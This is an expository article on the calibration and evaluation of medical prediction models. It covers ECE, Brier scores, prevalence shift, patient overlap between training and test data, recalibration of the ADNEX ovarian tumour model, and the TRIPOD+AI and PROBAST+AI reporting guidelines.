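When a model moves to another hospital, the prevalence of the disease usually changes. Suppose it falls from 25.5% to 5.5%, and patients with and without the disease are otherwise the same as before. Every patient's correct odds of having the disease are then about 5.9 times lower, so a prediction of 50% should become 15%. If nobody adjusts the model, it will overestimate every patient's risk, even though its AUROC hasn't changed.

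Case mix can change too. One hospital may see the disease at an earlier stage, when it is harder to detect, or have more patients with other conditions that look like it. Adjusting for prevalence cannot correct this. A different scanner, tissue stain or magnification can also change the model's output for the same patient.

*AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms* (Tassaddiq, Albarakati and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on PTB-XL, a public ECG database, to give probabilities for five labels. The network was tested, without adjustment, on 2,158 other recordings from PTB-XL and on 15,931 from Ningbo First Hospital in China. The average ECE over the five labels was 0.124 on PTB-XL and 0.210 on the Ningbo recordings. The average Brier score rose from 0.121 to 0.174, while the average AUROC fell only from 0.908 to 0.889. Chance inflates ECE less in larger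 test sets, so the difference in size does not explain the higher ECE at Ningbo.

| Label | Prevalence, PTB-XL | Prevalence, Ningbo | ECE, PTB-XL | ECE, Ningbo | AUROC, PTB-XL | AUROC, Ningbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 44.6% | 39.5% | 0.047 | 0.085 | 0.940 | 0.887 |
| Heart attack | 25.5% | 5.5% | 0.080 | 0.329 | 0.924 | 0.918 |
| ST/T changes | 24.1% | 42.7% | 0.119 | 0.138 | 0.932 | 0.846 |
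| Conduction disturbance | 23.0% | 29.4% | 0.159 | 0.157 | 0.920 | 0.906 |
| Thickened heart muscle | 12.1% | 4.0% | 0.216 | 0.339 | 0.824 | 0.885 |

ECE was worst for heart attack and thickened heart muscle, the two least common labels at Ningbo. AUROC barely changed for heart attack and rose for thickened heart muscle, so it did not reveal the poor calibration. When the network gave a heart attack probability of at least 62%, 75% of the recordings had that label in PTB-XL, but only 18% did at Ningbo. The scaled Brier score for heart attack fell from 0.45 to −3.1.

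Much of this error was probably avoidable. Tassaddiq and colleagues gave positive cases extra weight in training, from 1.2 for normal recordings to 7.1 for thickened heart muscle. Like balancing the classes, this should multiply the predicted odds by roughly the weight, and on PTB-XL the five labels rank in the same order by ECE as by weight. At Ningbo, the weights and the lower prevalence together would make the predicted odds about 17 times too high for heart attack and 23 times too high for thickened heart muscle. Prevalence doesn't explain everything, though. ST/T changes, which are abnormalities in the later part of each heartbeat's trace, were more common at Ningbo. That should have offset most of their weight, but their ECE still rose, and their AUROC fell more than any other label's.

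The Ningbo prevalences also depend on which recordings the researchers kept, since they left out those with none of the five labels. Only about 2.5% of the hospital's full set of 34,905 recordings had a heart attack label, so in routine use the network would probably overestimate that risk even more. The 95% interval for the average ECE at Ningbo, 0.207 to 0.212, is narrow because there are so many recordings, but it doesn't indicate how well calibrated the network would be at a third hospital.

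### Patients already suspected of having the disease

The chest X-ray study by Wang and colleagues shows the effect of case mix within one hospital's data. They grouped patients by risk estimated from earlier discharge notes and reported the adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that usually uses equal-mass bins. For 12 of 13 labels, this error was higher in the quarter of images with the highest estimated risk than in the quarter with the lowest. For lung opacity it was 0.014 in the lowest-risk quarter and 0.055 in the highest, and for fluid around the lungs it was 0.013 and 0.037. Each quarter had about 5,200 images, so chance is unlikely to explain differences this large, although it could explain some of the smaller ones.

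The scaled Brier score, however, was better in the high-risk quarter for eight of the 13 labels, including collapsed lung, for which it rose from 0.010 to 0.185. When few patients have a finding, even a useful model may score little or no better than a constant prediction, so the higher scores do not mean that the X-rays of high-risk patients were easier to read.

Wang and colleagues also paired each image that showed a finding with one that did not, from a patient with a similar prior risk. The calibration error then rose from 0.011 to 0.155 for a collapsed lung and from 0.020 to 0.261 for lung opacity. Most of the increase probably comes from the change in prevalence, not from how the model reads images. Pairing makes half the images positive, so a model calibrated to a much lower prevalence will underestimate the risk.

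The other method of removing the link between prior risk and diagnosis gives some images more weight but keeps the prevalence the same, so it gives a fairer estimate of how much the model's calibration depends on prior risk. With this method, the calibration error rose for ten of the 13 labels but never exceeded 0.033.

### Pooling hospitals with opposite errors

When a study pools patients from several hospitals, the ECE can depend on how many patients each hospital contributes. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of disease for 500 patients at each of two hospitals, and 40% of them have the disease at the first and 20% at the second. The ECE is 0.10 at each hospital, but the pooled ECE is 0 because 30% of all the patients have the disease. If the first hospital had supplied 900 of the 1,000 patients, the pooled ECE would be 0.08.

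The pooled Brier score includes the error but doesn't show which hospital's predictions are too low. With equal numbers of patients from each hospital, the score would be 0.21, compared with 0.20 if each hospital's predictions matched its own frequency.

*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* computes calibration separately for each centre and averages the results, because pooling centres with different prevalences lets overestimates and underestimates cancel. With ordinary training, the ECE was 0.135 on pooled data with equal-width bins, and 0.150 when averaged over centres with equal-mass bins. Cancellation may explain some of the difference, but so may the change of bins and the larger chance error from having only about 245 images per centre. With five hospitals of equal size, the part of ECE due to chance is √5, or about 2.2, times as large when ECE is computed separately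 for each hospital as when the data are pooled.

The researchers simulated the five centres in this study by dividing one public image collection into five parts with almost the same prevalence and recolouring each to imitate a different laboratory's stain. Good calibration on the recoloured images did not predict how the models would perform elsewhere. The researchers also tested two of their methods on 1,264 images of 150 patients from other institutions, taken at a higher magnification. AUROC, which had been 0.94 to 0.95 on held-out images from the original collection, fell to 0.58 for ordinary training and 0.50 for the new method. On images of a precancerous condition absent from the training data, the average predicted probability of cancer ranged from 0.35 to 0.99 depending on the random seed used in training.

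### Patients who appear in both training and test data

The public oral cancer collection has 1,224 images from 230 patients but does not record which images belong to which patient, so its users cannot be sure that the training and test sets contain different patients. If some patients are in both, the model may do well because it was trained on similar images of the same people, and a hospital could learn little from that result about how the model would perform on new patients.

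Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured the effect of having the same patients in the training and test data. They used 3,064 brain scan slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of tumour, and trained four networks on two kinds of split. The first kept all of a patient's slices together, in either the training or the test data. The second divided the slices at random, so nearly every patient had slices in both. Each test set had the same number of slices and the same mix of tumours under both methods.

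| Network | ECE, split by patient | ECE, split by image | Brier score, split by patient | Brier score, split by image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.032 | 0.003 | 0.088 | 0.022 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.038 | 0.009 | 0.105 | 0.039 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.099 | 0.038 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

The Brier scores use the scale from 0 to 2, and ECE compares confidence in the most likely tumour type with accuracy. For ResNet50, splitting by image reduced ECE by about 90% and the Brier score by about 75%. Even a perfectly calibrated network could easily have an ECE of 0.003 or more by chance. Balanced accuracy, the average share of correct answers across the three tumour types, rose from 94% to 98%.

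The researchers found no exact duplicate images, so removing duplicates would not have solved the problem. Different slices from one patient share anatomy, tumour position and often scanner settings. Li and Oluwadare cite an audit that found similar overlap in another brain scan collection. Of the test images that could be traced to this dataset, 95.5% came from a patient who also had images in the training set.

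It is less clear what the networks learned from the repeated patients. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the test slices fixed and added to the training data either other slices from the test patients or slices of the same tumour types from other patients. Adding slices from the test patients gave higher balanced accuracy in all four main comparisons, by 0.2 to 5.9 percentage points, but only one difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. This experiment concerned accuracy, so the evidence on calibration still comes from the original comparison.

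### Resampling patients instead of images

The same similarity between slices affects confidence intervals. An ordinary bootstrap draws images at random, as if they were independent. The brain scan dataset has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, or about 13 per patient. If a network always got all of a patient's slices right or all of them wrong, the slices would contain no more information about its accuracy than 233 independent images, and the interval should be about 3.6 times as wide as the ordinary bootstrap's. Real slices are less alike than that, so the right width is somewhere in between.

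Li and Oluwadare instead drew patients at random with replacement, within each tumour type, and kept all of each patient's slices. They repeated this 5,000 times, using the same draws for both ways of splitting the data, and recorded the difference in scores each time. For ResNet50, splitting by image lowered ECE by 0.029 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.046) and the Brier score by 0.066 (0.038 to 0.101). Both intervals exclude 0 even though they allow for the similarity between a patient's slices. However, drawing patients does not remove the upward bias of ECE, because each new sample adds its own chance error.

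To estimate whether a result will hold at another hospital, the analysis should treat each hospital, rather than each image or patient, as one observation. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* reports that the new method's AUROC was 1.2 percentage points higher than that of ordinary training, with an interval of 0.1 to 2.3 when the researchers resampled images. When they treated each of the five simulated centres as one observation and averaged repeated training runs, the difference was 0.5 points, with an interval of −1.5 to 2.5.

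## What to report beside the two scores

Treating each hospital as one observation gives a score a more realistic interval, but even a precise score doesn't show what is wrong with a model or how to fix it. The ovarian tumour model ADNEX helps show which other numbers do. Its developers trained it on 5,909 women who entered their studies between 1999 and 2012. Van Calster and colleagues computed 32 measures of its performance on 894 women from 2015 to 2019, 434 of whom had cancer, and put the predictions and outcomes online.

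### ADNEX before and after recalibration

The table gives some of their results, with 95% intervals in brackets for the original model.

| Measure | Original model | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 (0.89–0.93) | 0.91 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.23 (1.17–1.29) | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.81 (0.62–1.01) | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 (0.83–1.05) | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.133 (0.118–0.147) | 0.118 |
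| Scaled Brier score | 0.47 (0.41–0.53) | 0.53 |
| ECE | 0.091 (0.072–0.117) | 0.017 |
| Accuracy at a 10% threshold | 0.79 (0.77–0.82) | 0.69 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.443 (0.411–0.475) | 0.444 |

The Brier score and ECE alone do not show whether ADNEX's predictions are too high or too low, or how well it ranks women by risk. The AUROC measures the ranking, and the three rows below it describe the miscalibration.

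The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of patients who have the event by the sum of the predicted probabilities. ADNEX's predictions add up to about 353 cancers, and 434 patients had cancer, so the ratio is 1.23. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk on average.

The calibration intercept expresses the same kind of error on the log-odds scale. The analyst fits a logistic regression with a single unknown, a:

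log odds of cancer = a + log odds of the prediction

An intercept of 0.81 means the odds of cancer were about 2.2 times (e^0.81) what ADNEX predicted. Corrected for this, a prediction of 10% becomes 20%, 50% becomes 69%, and 90% becomes 95%. Van Calster and colleagues find the ratio more intuitive, but the intercept is more useful for correcting the predictions.

To get the calibration slope, the analyst also estimates a multiplier, b:

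log odds of cancer = a + b × log odds of the prediction

ADNEX's slope of 0.93 has an interval that includes 1, so the spread of its predictions was about right. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, although one table in the preprint's appendix reverses this meaning. Together, the ratio and the slope suggest that ADNEX's predictions were too low overall and that raising them all would be a simple fix.

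Papers use "intercept" for the value of a in either equation, and the two values can differ a lot. In the second equation, a is the log odds of the event among patients with a predicted risk of 50%. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 10% have a true risk of 25%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% have a true risk of 19%. If nearly all predictions are below 50%, this model underestimates almost everyone's risk, even though its intercept is 0, the ideal value. Liang and colleagues report this second kind of intercept in their kidney cancer study and say so. More papers should state which kind they report.

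Some models have both faults. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model of coronary artery disease that other researchers tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04, so the predicted odds were about 2.8 times too high on average, and the slope was 0.63. The disease was more common in Innsbruck (44%) than in the training data (31%), so from prevalence alone one would have expected the model to underestimate risk. The researchers who tested the model re-estimated its coefficients.

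### What recalibration did and did not change

Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX by fitting the second equation to the 894 women and then tested the result on the same women. This guarantees the ratio and slope of exactly 1 in the last column, so they are not evidence of how the new version would perform elsewhere.

The ECE of 0.017 is also optimistic. If the analysis used the ten equal groups shown in the calibration plot, even a perfectly calibrated model with this Brier score could have an average ECE of nearly 0.03 across new samples of 894 patients. The bootstrap interval for the recalibrated model's ECE runs from 0.019 to 0.050, which excludes the estimate. This is probably because each bootstrap sample adds its own chance error to the ECE, not because of a misprint.

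Net benefit barely changed, although ECE fell by more than 80%. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply that, at a 10% threshold, the recalibrated version flagged 427 women with cancer and 269 with benign tumours, while the original flagged 414 and 164. Recalibration found 13 more cancers but added 105 unnecessary advanced operations, or about eight for each extra cancer found. A surgeon with a 10% threshold would accept up to nine, so recalibration helps her slightly. Accuracy fell by ten percentage points because it counts both kinds of error equally.

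Net benefit also needs a comparison with treating everyone, because readers could otherwise easily overestimate how much the model adds. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.428. The original model's net benefit was 0.443, an improvement equivalent to about 1.4 more treated cancers per 100 women.

### Similar scores, different faults

A simulation in the preprint's appendix gives a harder test than ADNEX, whose one main fault a reader could perhaps have guessed. Van Calster and colleagues generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each, with known true probabilities and a prevalence of about 30%. They altered the probabilities in ten ways and averaged each measure over the datasets. The table shows the results for the true probabilities and four of the altered versions.

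| Predictions | Brier score | ECE | Observed-to-expected ratio | Slope | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.177 | 0.033 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.231 |
| Odds 2.1 times too high | 0.200 | 0.145 | 0.68 | 1.01 | 0.229 |
| Odds 2.7 times too low | 0.203 | 0.148 | 1.94 | 1.01 | 0.210 |
| Log odds doubled | 0.190 | 0.107 | 1.34 | 0.50 | 0.204 |
| Pushed away from 10% | 0.442 | 0.470 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.231 |

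The version with odds that are too high and the version with odds that are too low have almost the same Brier score and ECE, but the observed-to-expected ratio and net benefit both distinguish them. At a 10% threshold, treating everyone without using a model would have a net benefit of about 0.227. Doctors would do slightly better than that with the overestimates and worse with the underestimates.

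Doubling the log odds makes the predictions too extreme. Of the four altered versions, this one does best on both scores but has the lowest net benefit. In the last row, the researchers divided probabilities below 10% by ten and moved the rest close to 1. No patient crossed the threshold, so the decisions and the net benefit are the same as with the true probabilities, but the altered probabilities would badly mislead any patient who asked for her risk.

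Even the true probabilities have an ECE of 0.033. This is chance error, and it is close to the 0.034 that the earlier formula predicts for a perfectly calibrated model with ten bins.

### The guidance on 32 measures

The simulation comes from a guidance paper for people who test medical prediction models. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025) published the final version in *The Lancet Digital Health* as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. They judge each measure by whether it is proper, meaning that wrong probabilities cannot score better on average than the right ones. They also judge whether it has one clear purpose, either to describe the predictions statistically or to evaluate decisions while accounting for the harms of each error.

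Seventeen of the 32 measures pass both tests, 14 pass one, and only the F1 score fails both. The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision and leaves out healthy patients whom the model classifies correctly. For ADNEX, it fell from 0.82 to 0.76 when the probabilities improved. Accuracy fails the first test at any threshold other than 50%. The area under the precision-recall curve, which many researchers prefer for rare diseases, fails the second because it also leaves out correctly classified healthy patients and doesn't account for any harms.

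The Brier score and ECE both pass, but the 2024 preprint calls each of them "not inadvisable, but not essential either". It objects that ECE conceals the nature and direction of the miscalibration. It raises no objection to the Brier score itself, but describes separate measures of discrimination and calibration as more informative about a single model.

Rating ECE as passing is generous, because predicting the same probability for every patient can give a lower average ECE than the true probabilities. The true probabilities had the lowest ECE in the simulation, but none of the ten altered versions gave every patient the same prediction. Predicting the prevalence of 30.4% for everyone would give an average ECE of about 0.012, well below the 0.033 for the true probabilities.

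The guidance recommends four things as essential:

- the AUROC;
- a calibration plot, preferably with a smooth curve;
- a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, with a decision curve;
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the event.

The last of these is the least familiar. For ADNEX, it shows that most women with benign tumours had very low predictions, while predictions for women with cancer ranged widely from moderate to high. The published figures imply average predictions of about 15% for benign tumours and 66% for cancer. A surgeon can see from such a plot how often the model's prediction will be clearly low or high, which she can't learn from the AUROC or the Brier score. But the preprint rejects the difference between the two averages as a measure of quality, because wrong probabilities can increase it.

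The advice is less strict for internal validation, where researchers test a model on the same population they used to develop it. The average prediction then usually matches the prevalence, and the calibration slope may be enough to reveal overfitting. The preprint strongly recommends the full calibration plot when a model is tested at a new hospital.

### When the two scores are still worth reporting

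The Brier score is most useful for choosing between models on the same patients, which the guidance mostly doesn't address. Comparing their calibration plots and AUROCs doesn't always show which model is better overall, since one may rank patients better and the other may be better calibrated. The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number, and reporting a probability other than the true one can't improve that number on average.

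Two studies support this use. In the benchmark by Manokhin and Grønhaug, a constant prediction ranked first on the calibration index, while the same four classifiers led on both Brier score and log loss. Liang and colleagues compared 12 models that used both kidney scans and tumour measurements against models that used the scans alone. Adding the measurements improved the AUROC in all 12 comparisons, the Brier score in 11 and ECE in eight. The test set had 60 patients, so chance error in ECE could explain why it improved less often. When the team averaged the predictions of the combined models, the evidence of improvement was also stronger for the Brier score than for ECE.

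The Brier score can also show whether recalibration was worth doing. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that even beta calibration, the method that most often helped, improved the Brier score on held-out data in only 57.5% of cases. This disappointing result may be partly because they had to remove some of the training data to fit the recalibration. A team that recalibrates a model should report the score before and after, on patients it used for neither training nor recalibration.

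ECE has a different use, as a quick screen on large samples. Suppose a hospital runs 40 models and checks each one yearly on 20,000 patients. With ten bins and a Brier score of 0.10, chance adds at most about 0.006 to the ECE of a well-calibrated model. An ECE of 0.05 is then a clear sign of miscalibration, and someone should look at that model's calibration plot. This screen would have caught the ECG network whose ECE for heart attack was 0.329 at Ningbo.

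A significance test is a poor substitute for ECE when the sample is very large. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, long popular in medicine, groups patients by predicted risk and checks whether the gaps between predicted and observed risk are larger than chance would produce. With enough patients, the result can be significant even when the errors are too small to matter, and the p-value doesn't show their size. ECE at least gives the size in percentage points.

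When ECE is used as a screen, a high value on a large sample is a reason to investigate, but a low value doesn't rule out problems with the model. The cut-off for a high value must also suit the disease's prevalence, because almost any model of a rare disease has a low ECE.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

A paper that reports only the Brier score and ECE falls short of the main reporting guideline for medical prediction models, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), which covers models built with either regression or machine learning. The accompanying *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) sets discrimination and calibration, including calibration plots, as the minimum to report. The same item mentions smooth calibration curves and decision curves, but not the Brier score or ECE.

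Other items in the checklist deal with problems that distort both scores. Researchers should justify the sizes of the training and test sets separately. They should confirm that no patient's records are in both sets, and describe any recalibration, including for particular groups or hospitals. If they balanced the classes, they should explain why they did so and how they corrected the probabilities afterwards.

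TRIPOD+AI covers what a study should report. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging whether a study's results are believable, with 18 questions about how researchers tested the model. One asks whether they evaluated performance appropriately, and gives calibration, discrimination and net benefit as examples. Another asks whether they left the test set uncorrected for class imbalance. A "no" to any question is a warning, and the assessor decides how much it matters.

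Moons and colleagues separate bias, a systematic error in the estimate, from imprecision, which comes from a small test set and widens the interval around the estimate. ECE does not fit this division, because a small test set also raises its average value. An assessor who treats an ECE from 60 patients as only imprecise will therefore trust the estimate too much and may judge the model too harshly.

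The agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it seems, because six people, including Van Calster, Collins and Moons, helped write the guidance on 32 measures and both guidelines. However, PROBAST+AI went through three rounds of consultation, and 131 people answered the last one.

### How many patients a calibration curve needs

Asking for a calibration plot is reasonable only if the study has enough patients to draw one. According to the preprint, early recommendations ranged from 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. ADNEX's test set easily meets the stricter recommendation of 200 patients with the event and 200 without, but at a prevalence of 1%, a study would need 20,000 patients to meet it.

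Even 200 of each gives a rough curve. Splitting those 400 patients into ten groups leaves 40 in each, so an observed frequency of 20% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The ADNEX data have about 89 women per group, which gives a margin of 6 points for frequencies near 10% and 10 points near 50%. A smooth curve also uses information from patients with similar predicted risks and may be somewhat more precise, but it will still be rough if the study is small.

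A more useful question is probably how precise the calibration curve must be near the decision threshold. To measure a frequency of 10% to within 3 percentage points, a study needs about 380 patients with predictions close to 10%. If one patient in ten has such a prediction, the study needs about 3,800 patients in all. Van Calster and colleagues point to newer sample-size calculations for regression-based models and add that comparing the calibration of two models often takes more data than checking one.

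According to the 2019 article, reporting only the intercept and slope is defensible for small datasets, but these estimates can be imprecise too. In the kidney cancer study, the model with the lowest ECE had a slope of 0.91, which looks excellent, but the interval ran from 0.26 to 2.25, so its predictions could be far too extreme or far too moderate. The observed-to-expected ratio needs less data. For a rare event, 200 cases are enough to estimate it to within about 14%, and 50 cases to within about 28%.

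### Details that every reported score needs

A reader cannot interpret an ECE or a Brier score without knowing:

- how many patients the test set contains, how many have the finding, and whether some patients count more than once;
- where the patients came from, whether any were also in the training data, and whether the researchers balanced or filtered the test set;
- who or what decided that a patient had the finding;
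- whether the score covers one finding, an average over several, or only the most likely class;
- whether the researchers recalibrated the model, and on which patients;
- for ECE, the number and type of bins, and whether the gaps are absolute or squared;
- for the Brier score, whether the scale runs to 1 or 2, and what predicting the prevalence for everyone would score;
- the 95% interval, and whether it comes from resampling images, patients or hospitals.
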